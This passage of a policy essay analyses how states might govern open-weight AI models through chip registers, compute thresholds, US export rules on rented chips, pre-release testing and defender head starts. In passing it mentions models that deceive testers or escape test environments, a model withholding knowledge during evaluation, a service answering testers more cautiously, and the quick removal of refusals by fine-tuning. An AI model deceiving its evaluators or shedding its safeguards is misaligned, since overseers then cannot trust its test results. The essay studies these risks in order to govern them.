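Chips without these features will also keep working for years. Gomes compares the transition to the phase-out of leaded petrol, where governments tolerated old cars while new ones met a stricter standard. This comparison understates the risk, because one old car adds only a little pollution, whereas a single group of old chips could run a dangerous model for a whole criminal gang. Machines with no internet connection are less of a problem, because a chip could check an expiring licence by itself and slow down if nobody renewed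 it.

A government that can shut down dangerous computing can also shut down the computers of a newspaper or a rival company. To prevent such abuse, Gomes proposes requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, logging each one publicly, having the rules expire unless governments renew them, and giving civil society groups seats on the oversight body. Even friendly countries may hesitate to buy chips that foreigners can disable.

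### How inspectors could check the chips

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, examine how states could check each other's use of chips. Put in order, the main steps are:

1. Each state keeps a register of AI chips. Manufacturers report what they make and sell, and owners report transfers.
2. Each state declares its data centres. Other states compare the declarations with satellite images, electricity use and their own intelligence.
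3. Inspectors visit the declared sites, count the chips, examine how they are connected, and leave monitoring equipment behind.
4. The operator records what the chips do in a form that it cannot alter later, and the other side checks the records.
5. Mechanisms inside the chips measure or limit their work. A chip might stop running, for example, unless it received a new licence every month.

In the fourth step, the developer writes a plan before a training run that lists the data, the algorithm and the settings. During the run, its computers produce cryptographic commitments, which are short codes calculated from the data at each stage. A code reveals nothing about the data, but the developer cannot later find different data that would give the same code. Afterwards the developer sends the real data to a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected and guard together. Software there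 confirms that the data match the codes and that the run followed the rules, without showing the model to the inspectors or their tests to the developer.

The same method could cover the use of models, although checking every job would take too much computing. Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors check a random sample, chosen after the operator has handed over the codes. Suppose a company hides 50 forbidden jobs among 10,000. A sample of 200 jobs would include at least one of them about 64% of the time, and a sample of 600 about 95% of the time.

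| Check | Can states do it today? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Mostly | Duties to report, and the owners of some existing chips |
| Declared data centres | Yes, for large sites | A reliable way to find small ones |
| Inspections | Yes | Permission to enter sensitive sites |
| Workload checks | Only in part | A neutral data centre and tested monitoring equipment |
| New on-chip mechanisms | No | Working prototypes, then years to replace old chips |

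Some of the simpler checks could start soon. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) covers live video tours of a data centre in which an auditor, not the owner, directs the camera. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates chip registers as feasible in the near term, but describes counting operations on the chip as the most technically ambitious form of monitoring, with no functional prototypes.

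Equipment outside the chip may be quicker to build. Harack and colleagues think it might take as little as several months of focused work, and that both sides could inspect it more easily than a chip with billions of tiny parts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) takes this approach and records a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a group of chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current of an Nvidia H200 during training, ordinary use and non-AI work. Some recordings included bursts of training hidden inside work declared as serving customers, which is how a company might try to cheat. The test is useful, but it was done on a single chip in a lab, and an agreement would have to cover millions.

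Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute but could do so after five years of serious effort. Open models have recently taken well under a year to match closed ones, so several generations of open models would come out in those five years. The estimate applies to models that stay in monitored places, but Harack and colleagues call fine-tuning "nearly impossible to fully govern" once weights have spread widely.

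### Proving that nothing is hidden

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that Khrushchev offered three inspections a year while the United States wanted seven. The inspections mattered because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could tolerate, rather than findings from seismology. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed such intrusive checks.

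Hidden chips would cause the same problem. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find a data centre with the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which draws about 10 megawatts, because its cooling plant is unusually large for a fairly small building. In the test behind this figure, a computer program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

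The figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out deliberately concealed sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

A search that finds nothing reduces suspicion but cannot eliminate it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the US government thinks there is a 20% chance that China has a hidden computing cluster, and that a search would find a large cluster 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a large cluster exists falls to about 5%. If the suspected cluster is so small that a search would find it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 17%. The government must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because that cannot be settled by measurement.

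Daley draws three warnings from the history of arms control. First, access that reassures one side also exposes the other's secrets, such as how fast it can assemble computing power. Second, as analysis improves, inspectors can learn more from harmless-looking records, so the inspected state offers fewer of them. Third, opponents of an agreement can always point to the remaining doubt and ask for more inspections, which would expose more secrets. Daley wants both sides to test the methods together before their positions harden, including what each method would give away. Scientists took two decades to do this for nuclear tests.

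Daley recommends that inspectors be able to find serious cheating early enough for the other side to respond, which is a more modest standard than proof that nothing is hidden. Even this is hard to meet when a developer might publish the model. If inspectors discover a secret closed model a month after training ends, its owner may still have the only copy, but a month after an open model is released, the public already knows about it and can download it.

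### What a compute threshold catches

Most proposals for hardware control start from a compute threshold. A modern data-centre chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so each chip does about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in that time. A run of 10^26 operations therefore needs

10^26 / (3.5 × 10^21) ≈ 29,000 chips

for 100 days. At roughly a kilowatt per chip, they would draw 29 megawatts, nearly three times what satellites can reliably find.

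Modifying an existing model takes far less. Training needs about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a short piece of text. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens therefore takes

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 operations,

or about 12 days' work for one chip. In practice the job might not fit in one chip's memory, and somebody would rent 16 chips for 18 hours.

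Removing a model's refusals can take even less. Gomes cites AISI's finding that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes can be enough. If the attacker uses 100 examples of 500 tokens each, the same formula gives about 2 × 10^16 operations, which takes less than a minute on one chip. Running the model takes only about two operations per parameter for each token. An attack in which the model reads and writes 10 million tokens would take about an hour at full speed, or ten hours if the chip ran at a tenth of its usual efficiency.

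| Activity | Operations | Chips and time |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | 10^26 | 29,000 chips for 100 days |
| Fine-tuning on a billion tokens | 4.2 × 10^20 | 1 chip for 12 days |
| Using the model for an attack | 1.4 × 10^18 | 1 chip for 1 to 10 hours |
| Removing refusals | 2 × 10^16 | 1 chip for about a minute |

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and treats training with more than 10^23 as one sign that a model is general-purpose. Four treaty drafts in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would ban training above a limit, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The strictest draft, from the MIRI team, would also ban further training of an existing model above 10^23 operations, and would monitor training runs above 10^22 operations and clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. Even the 10^22 threshold is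 24 times the compute used by the fine-tuning run in the table.

Compute thresholds therefore cover training a model from scratch, but not modifying or using one. Lowering them enough to cover fine-tuning would hardly be practical. A single chip exceeds 10^20 operations in three days, so a threshold at that level would apply to almost everyone who owns an AI chip.

A more promising idea is to control which models run on registered chips. Harack and colleagues describe a system that could identify each model by its fingerprint and refuse to run unknown ones. This might stop a criminal from renting machines to run a banned version of Kimi K3. But every fine-tuned model has a new fingerprint, and well over a hundred new versions of Qwen alone appear each day. Somebody would have to approve all of them, or cloud companies would have to turn away many legitimate customers.

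### Ways round a threshold

A developer could split a large training run among many sites. If it put its 29,000 chips in 29 buildings of 1,000 each, satellites would probably not detect any of them. Splitting a run used to slow it down a lot because the chips had to exchange results constantly, but newer methods need much less communication. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that such decentralised training will work with little loss. They conclude that an agreement would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

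Governments could track chips from the factory instead of looking for the buildings that house them. A register would count all 29,000 chips whether they were at one site or 29. Using more sites also means more leases, power contracts and employees who might report something. The register would work well for new chips, but it would miss those already absent from existing records. If a million chips were unaccounted for, a secret training run of this size would need only 3% of them.

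Training runs that need less compute are also easier to hide. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 29,000 chips to train today would take about 360 in four years. Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but Koopmanschap and Barten find that the search for hidden sites would be the first measure to fail as they did. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones hold up better because both apply to individual chips. This is a good reason to build the register now, while a dangerous training run still needs a large building.

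Daley defends training compute as a measure, but only for the near term. Reasoning models can gain abilities by working longer on each problem, without a new training run to detect.

Consumer hardware is harder to control. Stored at four bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 35 gigabytes and fits on two good gaming cards. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio make such models easy to run at home. Harack and colleagues point out that the best gaming cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, and that an agreement might have to regulate them or have manufacturers limit their AI performance. Nvidia tried something similar in 2021, when it slowed cryptocurrency mining on some gaming cards, but miners eventually found ways around the limit. The size of the largest models is a better safeguard, since they still don't fit on home machines, though smaller models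 have tended to catch up within about a year.

Distillation gets around chip controls in a different way, since the student model benefits from computing that somebody else paid for. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Anthropic had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. If each exchange had 1,000 tokens, training a 70-billion-parameter model on all of them would take about 8 × 10^22 operations, which 24 chips could perform in 100 days. The developer would need a decent model to start from, but could download one.

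People familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot told Reuters that closed developers' blocks on distillation had slowed both companies. One source said Moonshot had switched to distilling models from Google and Meta. Blocking also works only while the model being distilled is closed, because nobody can stop a developer from distilling an open model on its own machines.

### The American rule on rented chips

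The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers.

A Bureau of Industry and Security rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this trade. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 750 H100s. The rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one, which partly addresses the problem of split training runs. It also applies to companies from other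 countries under American arms embargoes.

The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can apply to chips already abroad if their owner starts renting them to such customers. Suppliers must keep records of how data centres check their customers' identity and ownership. Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt. Some existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. The rule also formally abolished the unenforced export control on closed models' weights, so the United States now controls chips but not models.

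The limit mainly affects large training runs. 750 H100s can do about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days and 9.5 × 10^24 in a year, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Without a licence, a Chinese company could therefore rent enough computing power every 100 days for about 6,000 fine-tuning runs like the one in the table.

Moonshot seems especially exposed because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign providers. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that losing all overseas computing could stretch the usual six months between its major releases to 12 months or more. Kimi K4 might then not appear until around mid-2027. The Business Times reports that Moonshot is looking for chips to rent in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

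These forecasts come from unnamed people, the rule is only two weeks old, and the longer delay assumes a complete cut-off. The rule's effect will also be hard to separate from that of the blocks on distillation. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was already late, partly because of those blocks, and the rule could now push it into 2027. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the blocks to affect smaller updates first and the chip rule to affect the large training runs behind flagship models. Z.ai has since released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model, so a developer short of chips can still improve the models it has.

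Still, if the forecasts are roughly right, premise 4 is too pessimistic about new frontier models. Chip controls can delay an open-weight model by months, even if they don't mention open weights, but they cannot affect the copies of Kimi K3 that people already have.

The delay may not last. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that export rules did not cover selling computing capacity, so companies may challenge its authority. Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether such systems can sustain long training runs. If they can, the supply of chips will be less concentrated, and any register that leaves out Huawei's chips will be badly incomplete. Including them would require China to agree to declare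 chips that it is developing to escape American control.

Chip shortages may also encourage open release. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* observed in 2025 that Chinese developers without enough chips to serve their customers could publish the weights and let foreign companies run the models instead. Stricter chip limits could therefore slow Moonshot's next model and give the company another reason to publish its weights.

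## Common rules on when weights may be released

Chip controls can slow the development of an open-weight model, but its developer still decides whether to release it. That decision is the last point at which a rule can cover every copy. Governments can later require hosts and cloud companies to drop a banned model, which makes it harder to get but does not affect copies already on private disks. A common rule would set conditions that every developer near the frontier, in any country, must meet before releasing a model's weights.

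For now, developers mostly apply their own standards. Özcan and colleagues compare two decisions from 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek let anyone download its updated R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on an index of general ability that July. Such an index doesn't reliably measure weapons knowledge, so R1 may well have been the safer model, but the two companies had no common test that could have shown which was safer.

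### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues would replace the choice between open and closed with several tiers of access. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model crossed a safety threshold but was clearly useful to science, only vetted researchers could download it, through an application process like the one for UK Biobank medical data. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. A model that was unsafe even with these restrictions would stay with its developer.

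Government testing bodies such as AISI would set the thresholds. To show that a model meets one, a developer could present a safety case: a precise claim about the model, the evidence for it, and the argument connecting the two. The claim might be that somebody who spent $100,000 on fine-tuning the model would still get no useful help with growing a pathogen. The testers could then check this by spending $100,000 on fine-tuning the model themselves and seeing whether it gives such help.

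Özcan and colleagues would prefer formal international standards, but they think standards bodies work too slowly, so the testing institutes should agree on something in the meantime. Even specialists may find it hard to agree. In 2025 the US National Academies and RAND both reported that making a biological weapon with AI still took a lot of expertise, but RAND was much more worried about future developments. RAND had studied general-purpose language models, while the Academies had concentrated on specialised design tools. If one committee started from RAND's report and another from the Academies', they could easily set different thresholds.

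The tier for vetted researchers looks like the weakest part of the scheme. Meta tried something similar with its first Llama model in February 2023, and somebody leaked the weights about a week later. If each approved researcher had a 1% chance of leaking a model within a year, through theft or carelessness, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39% with 50 researchers and over 99% with 500. Unlike a leak from a medical database, which harms the people in it, a leaked model could be used against anybody. Gomes warns that people seek out unofficial copies when they lose lawful access, and a leak would supply those copies.

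A sandbox is safer because users cannot take a copy of the weights. But it amounts to a closed model with good access for researchers, and a hospital could not run it on its own machines. The restricted tiers therefore give up much of what people want from open weights, as Özcan and colleagues accept. They also accept that some future models may never be safe enough for any tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

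Their think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, has since refined the idea. Its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* proposes thresholds that depend on the field and the setting as well as the model's ability. It also suggests protecting the specialised data needed to fine-tune a model for a dangerous purpose, since that data can be harder to get than the model itself. This seems promising for biology, where much of the sensitive data comes from a limited number of laboratories. It would do less to prevent hacking, because anyone can find code and descriptions of old software flaws online.

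### What the law requires before release

The EU has the strictest rules. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and share it with companies that build on the model. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, to qualify for the exemption the developer must use a free and open-source licence, make no money from the model, and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it.

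The exemption does not apply to the most powerful models, which the EU generally identifies as those trained with more than 10^25 operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of these models must notify the Commission during development and take steps to make the model safe and secure, whether or not they plan to publish the weights. They do not need the Commission's permission to release the model. The Commission can order a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous model, but a recall is of little use once people have downloaded the weights.

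Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which Mistral reportedly agreed to do. Özcan and colleagues note that the code takes into account the difficulty of monitoring an open model after release, and puts more weight on safeguards beforehand and warnings to its users.

A company that modifies someone else's model takes on the developer's duties if it uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24, nearly 8,000 times the compute needed to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens. Hardly any modifier will use that much, and removing a model's refusals takes far less.

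The American rules are voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, directed agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other "trusted partners". Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order bars using this scheme to require a licence to publish models.

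Open-weight models seem to be outside even this voluntary scheme. At a closed meeting on 4 August, White House officials told American companies that the testing would not cover their Chinese rivals' open models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that American open models are exempt too. It is hard to be sure, because the government finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). CAISI can still download an open model and test it, as it did with GLM-5.2, so the exemption mostly means that the government has no arranged way to see such a model before release.

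Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has said that a formal regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours, but some AI companies disagree. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants compulsory reviews of both open and closed models, and The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI has called for compulsory testing of the most powerful ones. Both companies sell closed models, and The Decoder points out that compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded developers and could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market. That is a reason to look carefully at who writes the tests, though it doesn't show that testing is a bad idea.

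Congress is considering a stricter rule. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, a bill introduced on 10 November 2026. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before their first release and again before deploying substantial modifications. The NSA would have 30 days to test a model and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, so officials could not block a model by doing nothing. The NSA would still need a Chinese developer's cooperation to test its model before release.

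A rule on release can also require openness. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a bargain with the leading American laboratories, which want an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. This would give the laboratories a reason to accept tests before release, and would also give everyone involved a reason to want the models to pass.

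China's guidance is stricter than its law. A national standards committee, TC260, has issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers models that deceive their testers, break out of test environments or improve themselves, and calls for developers to check safety during training. But Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that the framework is only guidance. The binding rules apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. Some of these companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch, and regulators can inspect the training data.

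Zhao thinks publishing weights may not clearly count as offering a service. Moonshot also runs Kimi as a public service, which regulators presumably have some say over. However, a service can satisfy rules that focus on content, privacy and labelling even if its model is very good at writing exploits.

| | Before a developer publishes the weights of a very powerful model | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
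| EU | It must notify the Commission and reduce the risks | No approval needed, and a recall cannot reach downloaded copies |
| US | Nothing compulsory | Voluntary tests reportedly leave out open-weight models |
| China | Guidance asks for safety checks | Binding rules cover public services and may not cover weights |

The three systems could move closer together without becoming identical. The EU already requires notification, so the smallest useful change would be for the United States and China to require it too, and for all three to share the notices. A common test and a waiting period would be harder to agree on.

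### Testing a rival's open models

In June 2026 Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, and Stephen Casper, who led the review of open-weight safeguards discussed earlier, argued in The Wire China that open-weight models are an unusually good starting point for US-China cooperation. When one country makes a promise about a closed model, the other has to trust it or get access to its data centres to check. Anyone can download an open model, so an American institute can test DeepSeek's latest model on its own machines, and a Chinese institute can do the same with OpenAI's gpt-oss.

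Loke and Casper also think the two governments want similar things. Both promote open models for economic reasons, and both have begun to study the risks. CAISI tests Chinese models, and a think tank affiliated with the Chinese government has tested 15 leading Chinese open models for writing code. A serious incident, which Loke and Casper call a "Chernobyl Moment", could turn the public in both countries against open AI, so both governments have a reason to prevent one.

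They suggest starting with a technical working group that meets regularly, without a treaty. The group could later develop shared standards for high-risk open models, and eventually limits that also apply to closed ones. They admit that either side may be tempted to use safety standards to hold back the other. For example, if US officials proposed a threshold just above the best American open model and just below the best Chinese one, Chinese officials would be right to be suspicious.

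The difficulty with this argument is that a violation would be discovered only after the weights had spread. Suppose the two countries agree that nobody will publish a model that can write complete exploits for more than a tenth of the flaws in a browser test. A Chinese company then publishes one that can do so for half of them. American testers find out within days, and anybody can confirm it, but by then thousands of people have the model.

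The discovery would still warn defenders and settle whether a violation had happened. The company will also want to release another model in about six months, and the United States could threaten to withdraw from the agreement unless the Chinese government stops that release. This approach could work well enough for a capability that countries can tolerate leaking once, but not for one where a single release could do catastrophic damage.

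Moonshot offered Kimi K3 online 11 days before it published the weights, and the British and American institutes published their assessment on the seventh of those days. As a partial solution, a common rule could require every developer to offer a powerful model online for, say, 60 days before publishing its weights. Foreign testers could use it as ordinary customers. After the release, they could put the same questions to the downloaded model to check that the company had not swapped the model.

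Other developers have waited very different lengths of time between announcing a model and releasing its weights. Commey records that OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and published the largest version 264 days later, because it wanted time to study the risks. Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's R1 and gpt-oss all came out on the day they were announced, so outsiders could not test them as ordinary customers before the weights were public.

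Testing through an online service has its own problems. The testers' questions would pass through the developer's servers, so CAISI could not keep its tests private. A dishonest developer could recognise the testers and have the service answer them more cautiously. More seriously, customers can't modify a hosted model as freely as downloaded weights, and the main worry about open release is what people do with a model after modifying it. Giving the weights to the other country's institute early would solve this, but the developer would have to trust that institute to keep them secret. Loke and Casper chose open models because they seemed to require no such trust.

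Testing the weights also cannot directly show how a developer made the model. An agreement might require companies to filter virology papers out of their training data. Testers could measure how well the finished model answered virology questions, but a low score would not prove that the papers had been filtered out, because the model might be withholding what it learned or might simply be bad at the subject. An agreement that covered only open models would also give neither government any information about the other's closed or military systems.

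The two countries did agree to open a new dialogue on AI in September. The Indian Express reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wants it to cover uncontrollable agents and misuse by non-state actors, and that the US has proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of some security incidents. Open models would fit naturally into those talks, but agreeing on a rule for releasing weights would be a much bigger step than agreeing to share notices of incidents.

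### Whom withholding delays

Any rule that withholds weights also keeps them from people who would have used them for defence. Commey's model, used earlier to compare how much different groups gain from a release, is mainly about this problem. In it, a developer can keep its AI model closed, give it to selected defenders before publishing it, publish it at once with safeguards, or publish it at once with almost none.

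Each group finds a substitute for a withheld model at a steady rate λ, so it waits 1/λ on average. At the rates used earlier (0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders), the attackers wait an average of 1.05 years and the defenders 1.43 years.

Access today is worth more than access later, so Commey also applies a discount rate ρ, which starts at 0.35 a year. The average loss from having to wait then works out as

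loss = 1 / (λ + ρ).

Attackers lose 1/1.30, or 0.77, years' worth of access, and defenders lose 1/1.05, or 0.95. The model's main result is that when weights are withheld, defenders lose more access than attackers do whenever attackers find substitutes faster.

Developers may still have reason to withhold a model if it is far more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use from the model. After a year, publication has added 0.68 units of capability for attackers and 0.61 for defenders. In another example, attackers wait an average of five years for a substitute, while defenders wait eight months. Publication then adds 3.7 times as much capability for attackers as for defenders, so withholding works well.

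The calculation so far is for one developer acting alone. A common rule would change the rates at which attackers and defenders get substitutes, because other companies' open releases are one source of them. Commey adds up the rates of separate routes, so an invented split can illustrate the effect. Suppose both groups get substitutes from other open releases at a rate of 0.45 a year, while attackers get them by theft and other illegal means at a further 0.50 and defenders buy lawful access at a further 0.25.

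| | Attackers' average wait | Defenders' average wait |
|---|---|---|
| One developer withholds | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
| All developers withhold | 2 years | 4 years |
| All withhold, and defenders have a fast route to access | 2 years | About 3 months |

If every developer withholds, the attackers' average wait nearly doubles, but the defenders fall much further behind because they relied more on open releases. The last row adds an official programme that would give a defender access after three months on average. An agreement that restricted release without such a programme could worsen the problem Commey describes.

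The best argument for a common rule is its effect on opportunists, the group that withholding weights hinders most. If other companies keep publishing models, opportunists can download those instead. In the example, they would wait 2.2 years on average if only one developer withheld its weights. If every developer did, opportunists might have to wait until somebody leaked a model or sold them access.

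Some of Commey's assumptions are questionable. Commey treats access as all or nothing, but a real substitute may be good at finding flaws and poor at exploiting them. In the basic version, everyone can also use a model as soon as it is public, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. Commey also assumes that each group finds its substitute independently of the others. In practice, the most likely substitute for many people is the next strong open model, which attackers and defenders get on the same day. The more often both groups end up using the same new model, the less their waits differ.

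With the starting values, the best policy is to give selected defenders the AI model and publish it about 1.7 years later, though immediate release with safeguards does almost as well. Commey also tried 2,048 other combinations of values. Release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, early access for defenders in 31%, keeping the AI model closed in 18% and release with almost no safeguards in 7%. These shares are not probabilities, and they change with the range of values tried. Keeping the AI model closed was best in only 8% of combinations with a narrower range and 32% with a wider one. Commey's model is more useful for identifying what a release review should find out, such as how long hospitals would wait for a substitute and what protection they could have in place by then.

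### Using the head start

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a dangerous capability first appearing in a few expensive models and becoming cheap enough for almost anyone to use. In her April 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that governments should use this time to strengthen defences, because permanently preventing the capability's spread would require ever more intrusive controls.

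For cyberattack, the buffer is currently about four to eight months. Whether that is enough depends on how fast defenders work. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a defender with early access finishes its preparations before attackers find a substitute and before the model becomes public:

chance = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish their preparations, λ is the attackers' rate given earlier, and τ is the length of the head start in years. Commey's starting value for μ is 2.5, so preparations take about five months on average. The table compares this with a defender that takes two years, with λ at 0.95 in both cases.

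| Head start | Chance for a defender that takes 5 months | Chance for a defender that takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 18% | 4% |
| 4 months | 50% | 13% |
| 6 months | 60% | 18% |
| 1 year | 70% | 26% |

The 30 days in the American order are long enough to test a model but not to prepare for it. For the faster defender, going from four months to six adds about ten percentage points, and going from six to twelve adds roughly ten more. The slower defender would probably not be ready even after a year.

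Software is the easiest thing to prepare, because a browser's maker can fix a flaw and send the fix to most users within weeks. To give defenders a head start, Anthropic let about 50 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview in April and around 200 by June, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). But attackers can study a published fix to find the original flaw, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox, so an early fix protects only users who install it quickly.

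Someone also has to sort the reports, since a volunteer who maintains a small program can't deal with 200 at once. The June order created a clearinghouse for this, which the White House announced in July as Gold Eagle. It checks reports of flaws found with AI, decides which are most urgent and sends them to government and infrastructure defenders. Commey points out that the announcement included no figures on how quickly anyone had repaired the flaws, so it is too early to tell whether the clearinghouse works.

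According to Mondaq, the American order has no criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who worries that the government could use the choice to punish companies it dislikes. An international programme would have the same problem on a larger scale, because a list of trusted partners drawn up in Washington might include few organisations in China or Africa.

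Defenders also need models they can use in an emergency without being refused help, as Hugging Face was by hosted models in July. Commey suggests two remedies. Organisations such as power companies could keep a tested model on their own machines, or developers could offer an emergency mode to identified responders and review its use afterwards. The emergency mode would make a ban on open release easier for defenders to accept, provided that it was available at any hour.

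Companies that make synthetic DNA can help guard against biological attacks. A model may help someone design a dangerous virus, but that person still needs physical material, and many laboratories order DNA from these companies. The companies can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Screening helps whether the customer's advice came from an open model, a closed one or a textbook. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI design tools could disguise dangerous proteins from the screening software. A software fix then caught about 97% of the disguised versions that seemed most likely to work.

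A few months may be enough for a repair of that kind, but not for passing laws that make every supplier in every country screen its orders, or for dealing with desktop machines that let laboratories print DNA themselves. Özcan and colleagues also recommend closer oversight of laboratory equipment and ingredients, and joint exercises between countries. Governments could do all of this now, before they know which model will make it necessary. A long delay before release is much less valuable if governments start this work only when the delay begins.

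### Places where defences arrive late

Many of those who benefit from this preparation are in rich countries. The American order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, all in the United States. A clinic in a poor country may have no security staff and run software that its maker stopped repairing years ago. In the table above, such a clinic has at most an 18% chance of being ready after six months. If large banks become harder to attack during the delay, criminals may turn to places like this clinic instead.

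Supporters of open release reply, with good reason, that poorly funded defenders gain the most from open models. These defenders are not on lists of trusted partners and may not be able to afford the best closed services. But a clinic, for example, will not have 64 AI chips, so it would have to use a small model or pay a local company to run a larger one. Even if a model found every flaw in the clinic's network, the clinic would still have an old X-ray machine that nobody can update.

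Supporters of a delay can reply that software fixes reach more people than models do. If Google fixes a flaw in its browser, users in Malawi get the same update as users in Norway, and neither country needs an AI programme. This is probably the stronger reply, because the clinic needs only an internet connection and supported software. It does not hold for pirated and abandoned software, which is common in the places that most need help.

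An agreement could narrow the difference by reserving early access for response teams in poorer countries and paying for repairs to widely used free software. Commey would also have developers publish when defenders reach certain milestones, such as tested repairs for the most important programs, rather than simply on a fixed date. The milestones would have to be realistic, because developers who had to wait until every clinic was safe could never publish, and the clinics would also lose the benefits of open models.

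The Centre for Future Generations complains that European funding for AI goes largely to computing and model training, with comparatively little for defences against models that Europe does not control. The head start also ends for every country as soon as one developer publishes an equivalent model, and neither American nor Chinese law clearly requires developers to give any advance notice.

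## Why governments promote open models, and what they have agreed

A rule on release has to hold in every country with a capable developer. Premise 5 of the argument against agreements among states is that at least one such country will allow release. Several now encourage it. China, the United States and many countries with no frontier developer promote open models for different reasons, and some could change their policies more easily than others.

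### What China gains

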